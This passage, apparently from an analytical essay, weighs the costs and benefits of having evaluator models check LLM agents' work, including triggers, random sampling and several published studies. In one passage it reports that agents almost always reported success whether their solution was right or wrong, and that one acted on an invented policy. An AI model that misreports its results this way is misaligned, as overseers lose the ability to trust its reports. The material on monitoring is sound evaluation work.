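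In the music program, the first check cost $3.24 and the rebuild after it cost $36.89, much more than the $5 revision. At those prices and the same illustrative rates, a sound program would have to be worth at least $132 more than a faulty one to justify the check if p were 0.6, and $731 more if p were 0.9. Even false alarms that do no damage become expensive, because each one triggers a revision. A check during the work can also save money by shortening the work that follows, and *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) includes this saving in its cost formula for coding agents.

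The check itself can also be expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) measured several kinds of verifier on different tasks and found that checking a single output with one verifier could multiply the cost by up to 53 and the waiting time by up to 29. It ranks verifiers by their gain in accuracy minus a price times their cost, which is another form of the break-even condition.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between a basic evaluator and a better one. In the $100 example, raising the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.8 at p = 0.6 would repair another 4 outputs in 100. After subtracting the cost of the extra revisions, this improvement is worth $3.60 per check, compared with $0.90 at p = 0.9. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for a chain of agents, in which a check can remove errors that an agent inherits from the previous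 step. A more thorough check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the expected loss from the additional errors it removes. If the agents mostly introduce new errors themselves, even a perfect check of their inputs has limited value.

### Tasks that are too hard for the loop

According to the formula, a check gains the most on the hardest tasks if the other rates stay the same. Hegde's experiment with Llama-2 showed, however, that the repair rate can be very low on such tasks, and the catch rate may fall too. Suppose p falls to 0.2 in the $100 example, so that the generator fails four times out of five. With the other rates unchanged, a round would gain $23.60 at a cost of $6.50. If h fell to 0.3 and r to 0.2, it would gain $4.40 at a cost of $5.30, and the developer would lose money.

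*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how f and h change with the difficulty of the question. In the study, 15 models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged one another's answers without tools. The judges rejected a larger share of right answers (f) on harder questions. They tended to work out their own solution for comparison, and when it was wrong, they rejected correct answers that disagreed with it. The share of wrong answers they caught (h) showed no consistent relation to difficulty.

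A stronger generator lowered h. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to notice.

This is a second reason an evaluator can stop paying for itself after the generator is replaced. In the $100 example at p = 0.6, a fall in h from 0.68 to 0.17 would cut the gain from $12.40 to $2.20, while the round would still cost $4.64. The check would lose money even on tasks that the new generator got wrong as often as the old one. Buying a better judge may not restore the gain. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over a model with 7 billion parameters shrank when the answers came from strong generators.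 An evaluator that can run a program or query a database depends less on visible slips, so its catch rate may fall less, but the experiment did not include one.

Zhou and colleagues then kept only the answers that the judge had accepted. In mathematics, the gain was greatest for weak to medium generators, and it was 10 percentage points or less at both extremes of difficulty with either judge. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they compared types of task. The gain from a check by a different model tended to be larger on tasks the solvers already did better on, whereas it would be larger on harder tasks if difficulty alone made a check worthwhile. Their data also support Stav and colleagues' explanation of why strong models gain little from a separate check of their own work. Qwen3 checked itself unprompted in 96% of its answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5.

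*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results on hard problems. It split solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems into steps, had three models judge the steps they had written, and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. In almost every case, a model judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would be right about exactly the correct steps and so would match the solver's score. The result shows that the models did better than blind approval, but not how many of the faulty steps they caught.

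Anthropic's measurements of its own product fit the condition better. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the task success rate was up to 10 points higher with Outcomes than with an ordinary prompting loop, and that the gains were largest on the hardest problems. Success in producing Word documents rose by 8.4% and PowerPoint files by 10.1%. These gains need not conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, because a company's hardest test problems may still be ones that its model can solve after a correction.

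If completing a task successfully is worth $100, a 10-point gain in the success rate is worth $10, so Outcomes is worth using if its checks and revisions cost less than that per task. Anthropic doesn't report their cost or the success rates before the gain. It also doesn't say whether the agents in the standard loop had the rubric. If they didn't, some of the gain may have come from the rubric rather than the checks, because the criteria alone improved the first version of each page in the web design experiment.

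### More attempts

The break-even condition compares a check with no check, but the same money could also buy more attempts, more reasoning, a stronger model or a fixed test. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that hand work to one another, includes this trade-off by subtracting the tokens for the checker and one retry from the budget of the agent being checked. Even a checker with a high catch rate may then not be worth using, because the agent has fewer tokens left for the work.

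The simplest alternative is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this kind of vote with a method in which the model checks each solution repeatedly and the harness picks the one with the best average verdict. They counted the computing cost as

cost = solutions × (1 + λ × checks per solution)

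where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With λ = 2 and 32 checks, one checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones.

Earlier comparisons held the number of solutions equal, which made checking look efficient. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks matched the vote while using a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues also counted the computing used by the checks, the model needed 8 times as much computing with checking to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. The pattern held for a larger model, for science questions and for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, though QwQ-32B needed only 4 times as much computing to match the vote.

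Checking helped most on the hardest level of problems, where it improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms at high computing budgets. This agrees with Anthropic's condition, but the gain required a lot of computing. A model trained specifically to check solutions needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computing that an untrained one needed for the same result.

A checker that uses less computing can make the check worthwhile. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) used a trained model that scores each solution without writing out any reasoning. On its own, the scorer did worse than a plain vote among the solutions. Weighting the votes by its scores beat the plain vote by up to 5.1% on a set of competition problems, with only 2% more computing.

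Voting works only when many answers can be identical. A harness can't choose among 22 different game makers by vote, so for applications and reports it needs some way to recognise a good attempt. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) studied a case where checking an attempt is free. They used 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site whose automatic judge accepts or rejects each program. With up to $2 per problem, they compared repeated single attempts, one long run by an agent that could test and debug its code, and three shorter agent runs. Repeated single attempts solved more problems for the same money and for the same number of model calls.

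Dong and Shigida also prove a rule for choosing between methods. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and costs c, then a developer with a large fixed budget should repeat the method with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

For the game maker, the $200 spent on the harness would have paid for about 22 of the single agent's $9 runs. If one in ten of those runs produced a working game, 22 runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one, so the harness would need to succeed about nine times in ten to do as well. If the single agent never succeeded, the harness would be better at any success rate above zero. Rajasekaran ran the single agent only once, so its true success rate could be anywhere between zero and one in ten. A developer who ran it 22 times would also need an evaluator to find a working game among the results.

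### More reasoning or more agents

A developer can also raise the generator's token limit so that it can reason for longer before answering. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared this approach with checking, using Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. In the checked version, the same model had to test its first answer in at least two ways and change it only if a test failed. In the longer version, the model had twice the token limit for its first attempt and no check. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

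| Questions | One attempt | One attempt, then a check | Longer first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.0% (4,313) | 75.5% (8,125) | 76.0% (5,124) |
| School mathematics | 93.4% (1,180) | 93.4% (2,932) | 94.5% (1,157) |
| Common sense | 76.5% (2,234) | 72.3% (4,794) | – |

The mathematics results follow the break-even logic, since the check helped a great deal where the model was right 59% of the time and not at all where it was right 93% of the time. The common-sense questions show that p alone is a poor guide. Based on the published counts, the check repaired about 46% of the wrong answers in competition mathematics and broke 4% of the right ones. On common-sense questions, it repaired about 8% of the wrong answers and broke about 8% of the right ones. At the common-sense rates, a check improves accuracy only if the model starts below about 49%, and this model started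 at 76%.

On competition mathematics, a first attempt with a higher token limit did as well as the check and used 37% fewer tokens. Many of the original failures were answers cut off by the token limit, and raising the limit prevents these with fewer tokens than a second call needs to repair them. On the school problems, the check raised accuracy from 16% to 53% on the 38 unfinished answers but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the finished ones. Dip and colleagues recommend adjusting the generator's budget before adding a check. Their checker was the generator itself, without tools or new evidence, so a separate evaluator might have repaired more.

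Comparisons of single agents with teams support the same conclusion. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested single agents and teams on questions that require several facts, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. A single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, except where it could no longer make good use of its context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, mostly of agents that debate or pool their answers. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 cases, but they lost that advantage in 53 of them when the single model could also draw several samples. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that could draw several samples. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average does not describe the whole field.

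*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) comes closest to quantifying Anthropic's condition. Across 260 configurations, adding agents had diminishing returns once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. But the effect ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis to a 70% decline on a planning test, so the kind of task mattered as much as its difficulty.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the 45% figure in customer service and found the single agent better at every level of capability, for a fraction of the cost. But only two of its test conditions were clearly below 45%, and its planning agent could not see the tools it was giving orders about. In both studies the agents mainly divided up the work, whereas an evaluator judges another agent's work. 45% is the wrong limit for an evaluator, because an evaluator's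 break-even point depends on the stakes and was 78% in the $100 example.

### A stronger model or a fixed test

Paying for a stronger generator raises p directly and avoids false alarms, and in Xiang and colleagues' experiment it was the cheaper way to reach the best score. Pairing a weak generator with a strong judge can also be economical. Zhou and colleagues suggest this because when GPT-4o filtered the answers to one group of 181 mathematics problems, the gap between the small Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Before choosing this pairing, a developer should test how well the judge scores when it answers the questions itself.

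A fixed test is usually the cheapest option where one exists. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared tools for detecting faulty references in academic papers. Checkers based on language models cost about a hundred times as much per reference as rule-based tools, and agent versions cost another two to five times as much without improving in proportion. One rule-based tool performed comparably without calling a model. A larger share of alarms are false when few references are faulty, so *HALLMARK* recommends model-based checking only where faults are common or a person will review the alarms.

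A fixed test would also have caught the worst fault in the single agent's game maker. A short script that pressed an arrow key and checked for movement would have cost almost nothing, and the agent could have repaired the fault without spending much more than its original $9. But somebody would have had to think of that test beforehand. An evaluator that explores the program can find faults nobody thought to test for, such as the one in the delete key, which appeared only when a user had selected a character in one particular way.

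## Calling the evaluator only for some tasks

A developer can have the evaluator check only some outputs by giving the harness a trigger, a rule that decides when to call the evaluator. In the previous section's $100 example, with a generator that is right 90% of the time, checking every output costs $4.75 per output and gains only $1.20. Suppose a trigger selects 7 of the 10 faulty outputs in every 100, along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 72% of these 25 outputs are sound, so checking them gains $6.96 per output and costs $5.20. The other three faulty outputs never reach the evaluator, and which faults are missed depends on the trigger.

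### The stage and size of the work

A harness can call the evaluator at set stages, such as after the plan or at the end, or only when a task is large. GitHub uses both rules in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. In April 2026 GitHub added a reviewer named Rubber Duck, which Copilot can call during complex work after drafting a plan, after making a complicated change, and after writing tests but before running them.

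Rubber Duck runs on a model from a different family than the main agent's. At launch, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. In May 2026, GitHub replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and added a Claude reviewer for sessions that run on GPT. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer can read the code but not edit it, and its instructions tell it not to comment on style or naming. The main agent decides when to ask for a review and what to do with the findings, and it usually skips the review for small, well-understood changes.

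GitHub tested the arrangement on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large and difficult problems from open-source projects. Adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet's score and that of the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that spanned three or more files and would normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet with Rubber Duck scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone, and on the hardest problems it scored 4.8% higher. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. In another, it found that new code no longer wrote a stored value that three other files still read.

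GitHub gives no absolute scores, so the size of the gain is unclear. Rubber Duck added about 3 points if Sonnet and Opus were 4 points apart, but less than 1 if they were 1 point apart. The reviewer's strength may also explain part of the gain, since GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the four reviewers in Song's experiment with planted errors. GitHub does not report how many of these problems GPT-5.4 solves alone or how Sonnet does with Opus as its reviewer. The test also did not call the reviewer at other stages, so it cannot show whether GitHub chose the right ones.

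*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) did compare stages in a pilot experiment. A coding agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 worked through the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. At the chosen steps, it proposed five possible actions, such as commands or edits, and the same model picked the one to run.

| Steps at which the model compared actions | Share of steps | Problems solved | Cost relative to no checks |
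|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While making the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| When declaring the work finished | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking at the end beat checking every fifth step, used a fifth as many checks, and cost less. But each row with checks comes from a single run, and the 1.6-point difference amounts to eight problems. The costs of the stage-based rows also leave out the separate model that classified each step by stage. The pilot is better evidence that frequent checks waste money than that the end is the best time to check. GitHub expects reviewing plans to help most, but the pilot did not test that as a separate stage.

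A stage trigger misses faults that arise after its last check, and it spends as much on easy tasks as on hard ones. If the evaluator checks the plan, corrections are cheap, but there is no code to test yet. A check at the end covers the whole result, but by then a repair may mean an expensive rebuild, as in the music program.

A size trigger misses small changes with large effects. Rubber Duck once found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which silently removed three of four filter categories from every search. GitHub describes this as a one-line bug, and a rule that counted changed lines would miss it in a small patch. Size also has to be estimated when the trigger fires early, because the number of steps isn't known until the agent finishes the task.

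### A low score from a cheap model

A cheap model can read everything the generator does and call for a closer look only when something seems wrong. The full system that Zou and colleagues built, SWE-Verifier, works this way at each step of a coding task:

1. The coding agent proposes an action.
2. A small model, trained from Qwen3.5-4B, scores the action from 0 to 1. The best version first writes a checklist for judging the action and then scores the action against it.
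3. If the score is above a threshold, the harness runs the action.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them too, and the harness runs the action with the highest score.

Unlike an evaluator agent, SWE-Verifier scores actions before they are run and gives the generator no criticism to act on. To train it, Zou and colleagues collected 500 successful runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sampled alternative actions at many of the steps, and ran those actions to get their results. GPT-5.6 then scored each action using its result, and SWE-Verifier, a small model, learned to predict the scores without the results.

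The table gives the main results for MiniMax-M2.7 on all 500 problems.

| Method | Problems solved | Steps with a comparison | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Three complete runs, then choose one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | – | 3.50 |
| Every step, MiniMax judges | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 100% | 3.35 |
| Every step, untrained small model judges | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 100% | 2.26 |
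| Low scores only, untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 12.61% | 1.20 |
| Low scores only, trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 3.43% | 1.09 |

SWE-Verifier solved 1.73 percentage points more problems than the agent without checks, or about nine problems, and cost 9% more. When MiniMax compared actions at every step, the cost more than tripled and the result was no better. These results strongly favor selective over constant checking on cost, but they are weaker evidence that selective checking beats no checking, because the error ranges of those two results overlap. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold using 202 of the same 500 problems, which may have inflated the result.

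They then used a single threshold, without further tuning, for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of problems it solved rose from 72.60% ± 0.53 to 74.27% ± 1.01 at 1.13 times the cost. These ranges do not overlap, so this is better evidence of a real gain, though the gain is just as small.

The costs in the table don't include running the small model. It compares alternatives at only 3.43% of steps, but it scores the proposed action at every step, or about 46 times per run. A developer who rents hardware for the small model would pay more than the table shows.

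SWE-bench Verified is also now a doubtful measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Both faults affect runs with and without SWE-Verifier, but the two differ by nine problems, and a few bad tests could account for much of that difference.

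Raising the threshold, so that more actions fell below it, did not help. On the 202 problems, a simpler trained version solved 72.28% when it compared actions at 0.47% of steps and 67.16% when it compared them at every step. The agent without checks solved 68.48%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model was trained on clearly different actions, whereas the alternatives one agent proposes may differ only slightly. The small model may therefore be better at detecting a bad action than at choosing among similar ones.

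A warning can also come from the generator's own probabilities, without a second model. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) tests this with small models in simulations where the agent picks each action from a list. The harness computes the generator's probability for each action and calls a critic if the probability is spread over many actions or if the top two are nearly tied. The critic is the same model with a different prompt, and the agent takes the action the critic suggests.

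On household tasks in a text simulation, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 78.3% of the time with this trigger, 62.0% with a critic at every step and 33.0% with no critic. Constant criticism used five times as many tokens as selective criticism. In all three versions, the harness also retrained the generator on its own successful runs. An older method with constant criticism reached 74.2% with the same retraining, so part of the 16-point advantage over constant criticism may come from how the critic worked rather than when it was called. The selective method needs access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of actions. A coding agent has no such list because it can write any command.

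An evaluator that is called only when a score is low will miss mistakes that get a high score. A cheap scoring model is usually weaker than the generator, so it may give a high score to a subtle mistake that only a stronger model would detect. Using the generator's own probabilities as the score has a similar problem, because the generator sometimes assigns a high probability to the wrong action.

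### The generator's own request

The generator can also decide when it needs help. Anthropic sells a service that works this way, though with an adviser rather than an evaluator. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a cheaper model that does the work and consults a stronger one when it meets a decision it can't reasonably solve. The adviser reads the whole conversation, has no tools, and returns a plan or a correction. The results depend partly on how reliably the cheaper model detects that it needs help.

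Anthropic's *Advisor tool* reports that models tend to ask for advice too rarely on coding tasks. Anthropic tried two remedies: a short reminder if the model had not asked by its second turn, and instructions that required it to ask before its first change to any file.

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Claude Haiku 4.5 | About +7 points |
| Reminder | Claude Sonnet | No measurable effect |
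| Reminder | Claude Opus | Slightly lower |
| Compulsory request | Claude Haiku 4.5, coding | About +7.5 points |
| Compulsory request | Claude Haiku 4.5, web browsing | About −4 points |
| Compulsory request | Claude Opus, tasks where it asked too rarely | About +7 to +10 points |
| Compulsory request | Claude Opus, mixed tasks | Roughly none |

Timing also matters. On tasks where models normally first asked for advice at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic's explanation is that an early request can replace a later one that would have given the adviser more information. Developers therefore need to know when the generator normally asks before they try to change the timing.

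Telling a generator that its work will be checked can also change how it works. In one version of the pilot, Zou and colleagues told MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its actions and asked it to supply varied alternatives. With three alternatives per step, it solved 70.2% of the problems, compared with 76.2% when the harness made the same kind of comparison without telling the model. The agent's actions changed most where it would normally have moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

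If the generator decides when to call the evaluator, errors it does not detect can go unchecked. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), all the tested models overestimated how many of 1,140 Python tasks they would solve. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, so a generator's request for help is worth acting on.

Doubts that arise during the work seem less informative. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident in 97% of its runs, but the average confidence of successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. A harness that called the evaluator whenever confidence fell would check nearly every run.

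### Signs of being stuck

A program can detect signs that an agent is repeating itself without making progress. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the harness count how many times in a row an agent made the same tool call with the same arguments, and send the agent a reminder when the count reached a set number. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also looks for repeated errors and for an agent that keeps rereading the same material without making an edit. It needs no model call because the trace already contains this information.

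Exact matching misses an agent that alternates between two or three useless actions. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, has rules that detect this pattern and repeated actions near the same spot on the screen. When a rule fires, a model must confirm that the agent is in a loop. The model's prompt leaves out the rule's evidence so that it can't bias the answer.

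Confirmation matters because repetition can be productive, as when each test run fails for a new reason. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), the confirming model reads a digest of the last 24 actions and the recent errors, and is told to leave the agent alone if there is any sign of progress. *Wink* (2026) runs an observer alongside a coding agent, so the agent does not have to wait for each check. When the agent misbehaves, the observer adds guidance to the agent's conversation.

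A stuck agent may have already identified the problem but be unable to fix it. In that case, a new plan, a stronger model or an early stop may be a better use of the money than an evaluator.

This trigger also misses every run that goes smoothly to a wrong result. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that did business tasks by writing code for a company's management software. The software returned an error message when a request was badly formed, which the agent then corrected, but it returned no message when a request violated company policy. One agent decided, without any evidence in the system, that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge, and wrote working code on that basis. The agents almost always reported success, whether their solution was right or wrong.

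### Measuring the reliability limit

A system that calls the evaluator based on the type of task doesn't have to detect warning signs in the generator's work. But the developer first has to record how often the generator succeeds at each type, to find out which types it can't do reliably.

The developer can sort tasks into types that the harness can recognise in advance, such as new forms, database changes and research briefs. The generator then does a sample of each type without the evaluator, and people or trustworthy tests judge the results. If 27 of 30 outputs are sound, the measured reliability is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 97%. That range includes the break-even point of 78% in the $100 example, so the developer can't tell from this sample whether a check is worthwhile. If 90 of 100 outputs are sound, the interval runs from 83% to 94%, which is all above the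 break-even point, so the developer can leave the check out.

The result applies only to the settings tested. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% on a set of 50 very hard coding tasks at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $5.35 to $19.00. At low effort, Claude may also skip checks of its own work. A developer who lowers the effort setting to save money has to measure the limit again.

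An agent's success rate without the evaluator shows how many failures there are to fix, but not whether the evaluator can help fix them. To find out, the developer compares results with and without the evaluator, keeping everything else the same. Something other than the evaluator must score the results, because the evaluator will give high scores to outputs it has already approved.

Fan and colleagues show how to run such a comparison, although they tested planning rather than an evaluator. They switched off the tool and instructions for keeping a written plan, kept the rest of the harness fixed, and repeated this with four models of different strength. Planning raised the success rate of the weaker models. For the stronger ones, it made little difference to success but lowered the cost, mainly by removing redundant checks after an edit. The same component can therefore help different models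 in different ways, and a developer who records only success rates may discard one that saves money.

These comparisons need more tasks than one might expect. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 7 succeed only with the evaluator and 3 succeed only without it. If the evaluator made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three. A split of 12 to 3 or worse would occur about one time in 28. If the harness saves the generator's first version before the evaluator sees it, a single run supplies both results, which halves the cost of the comparison and removes the variation between runs. This is a fair test only if the evaluator has not influenced that first version, for example by agreeing on criteria with the generator beforehand.

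The developer has to repeat all this for each new model, because the limit can move a long way, as it did when Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Old instructions to check can become wasteful. Martin deliberately put outdated instructions in prompts for a customer-support agent, and the instruction to "verify twice" made Opus 5 look up the order a second time on every refund. Removing six kinds of outdated instruction when moving to Opus 5.5 cut the cost by a further 9%. Accuracy also rose by about 2 points, but Martin attributes this to fixing other faults in the prompts.

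Martin's work also shows why the final measurement needs new tasks. Settings found by an automated search reached 98.9% accuracy on the support tickets used for tuning, but 90.5% on 14 new tickets. That was still better than the original set-up's 78.6%.

### Confident errors and random checks

One objection to triggers is that they miss the most dangerous errors, which give no sign of trouble. The generator's confidence is high, the run is short and smooth, and the task is of a type that usually goes well, so no trigger fires and the evaluator never checks the work.

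Results from Kaddour and colleagues suggest that such errors are common. When agents reviewed finished patches, they gave 72% of the failed ones at least a 70% chance of being correct. A harness that called the evaluator only for estimates below 70% would have left all of these failures unchecked. Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced the share to 45%. Consulting more models did not solve the problem. For 87% of the tasks, three models agreed before the work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

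Random checks can find confident errors that no trigger selects. The harness sends the evaluator a fixed share of the outputs that no trigger selected, chosen using a random number that the generator cannot predict or influence. Each of these outputs is then equally likely to be checked, however confident the generator was.

Random checks catch few errors directly. Suppose 1,000 outputs don't set off the trigger, 100 of them are faulty, and the harness checks a random 5%. About five faulty outputs reach the evaluator, which finds about three at a catch rate of 60%. Random checks are mainly useful for estimating how reliable the unchecked work is. Without them, the developer would only have data on outputs that already looked doubtful, so the generator would seem worse than it is and the trigger's misses would go unnoticed. If outputs that didn't set off the trigger are faulty almost as often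 as those that did, the trigger is not working.

The evaluator is poorly suited to measuring reliability on this sample. With the illustrative rates from the first section, it would pass about 85% of the 50 sampled outputs, which the correction given there converts to an estimated reliability of 90%. But the correction also magnifies chance variation, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 780 checks. If people judged the same 50 outputs and found 45 sound, the interval would run from 79% to 96%. A developer should therefore have people or a more thorough evaluator judge the random sample, even if a cheaper evaluator does the routine checks.

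Continuing to sample tasks also keeps the estimates of solo reliability current, since users may begin to ask for harder things or an outside service may change without notice. The harness can sample new types of task more heavily at first and less as evidence builds up, as long as the developer weights the results to account for the different rates.

### The harm an error would do

The triggers so far are meant to predict whether the work is wrong. A harness can also decide whether to call the evaluator based on the consequences of an error. GitHub recommends Rubber Duck for high-stakes tasks, where a missed error would have serious consequences. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a design guide without experiments of its own, calls for a person's approval before any irreversible action. For the volunteer form, the harness could skip the check when the agent changes the button's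 colour but always run it before a command that deletes old entries.

The break-even condition explains why this makes sense, and Park and colleagues derive a simpler rule of the same kind for their critic. By their rule, if a correction is worth $100, a $4 check that corrects 30% of errors is worthwhile only when the probability of an error exceeds 13%, but that threshold falls to 0.13% if a correction is worth $10,000. A check can therefore be worthwhile even on tasks the generator does reliably by ordinary standards, if correcting an error is valuable enough.

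Their rule leaves out false alarms, which also do more costly damage as the stakes rise. Suppose a generator is right 99% of the time on $10,000 tasks, and the other rates and costs match the $100 example. If the harness can undo any damage, a check gains $30 on average and costs $4.53, including revisions. But if a fifth of the false alarms lead to a revision that breaks a sound result, the developer loses $168 on average before paying for the check. On such tasks, a rejection should therefore pause the work and bring in a person instead of starting an automatic revision.

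A harm trigger misses damage that nobody foresaw. Developers usually write a list of dangerous actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. The list may leave out edits to settings files, even though such an edit can expose private data. The trigger also misses small errors that add up over thousands of tasks.
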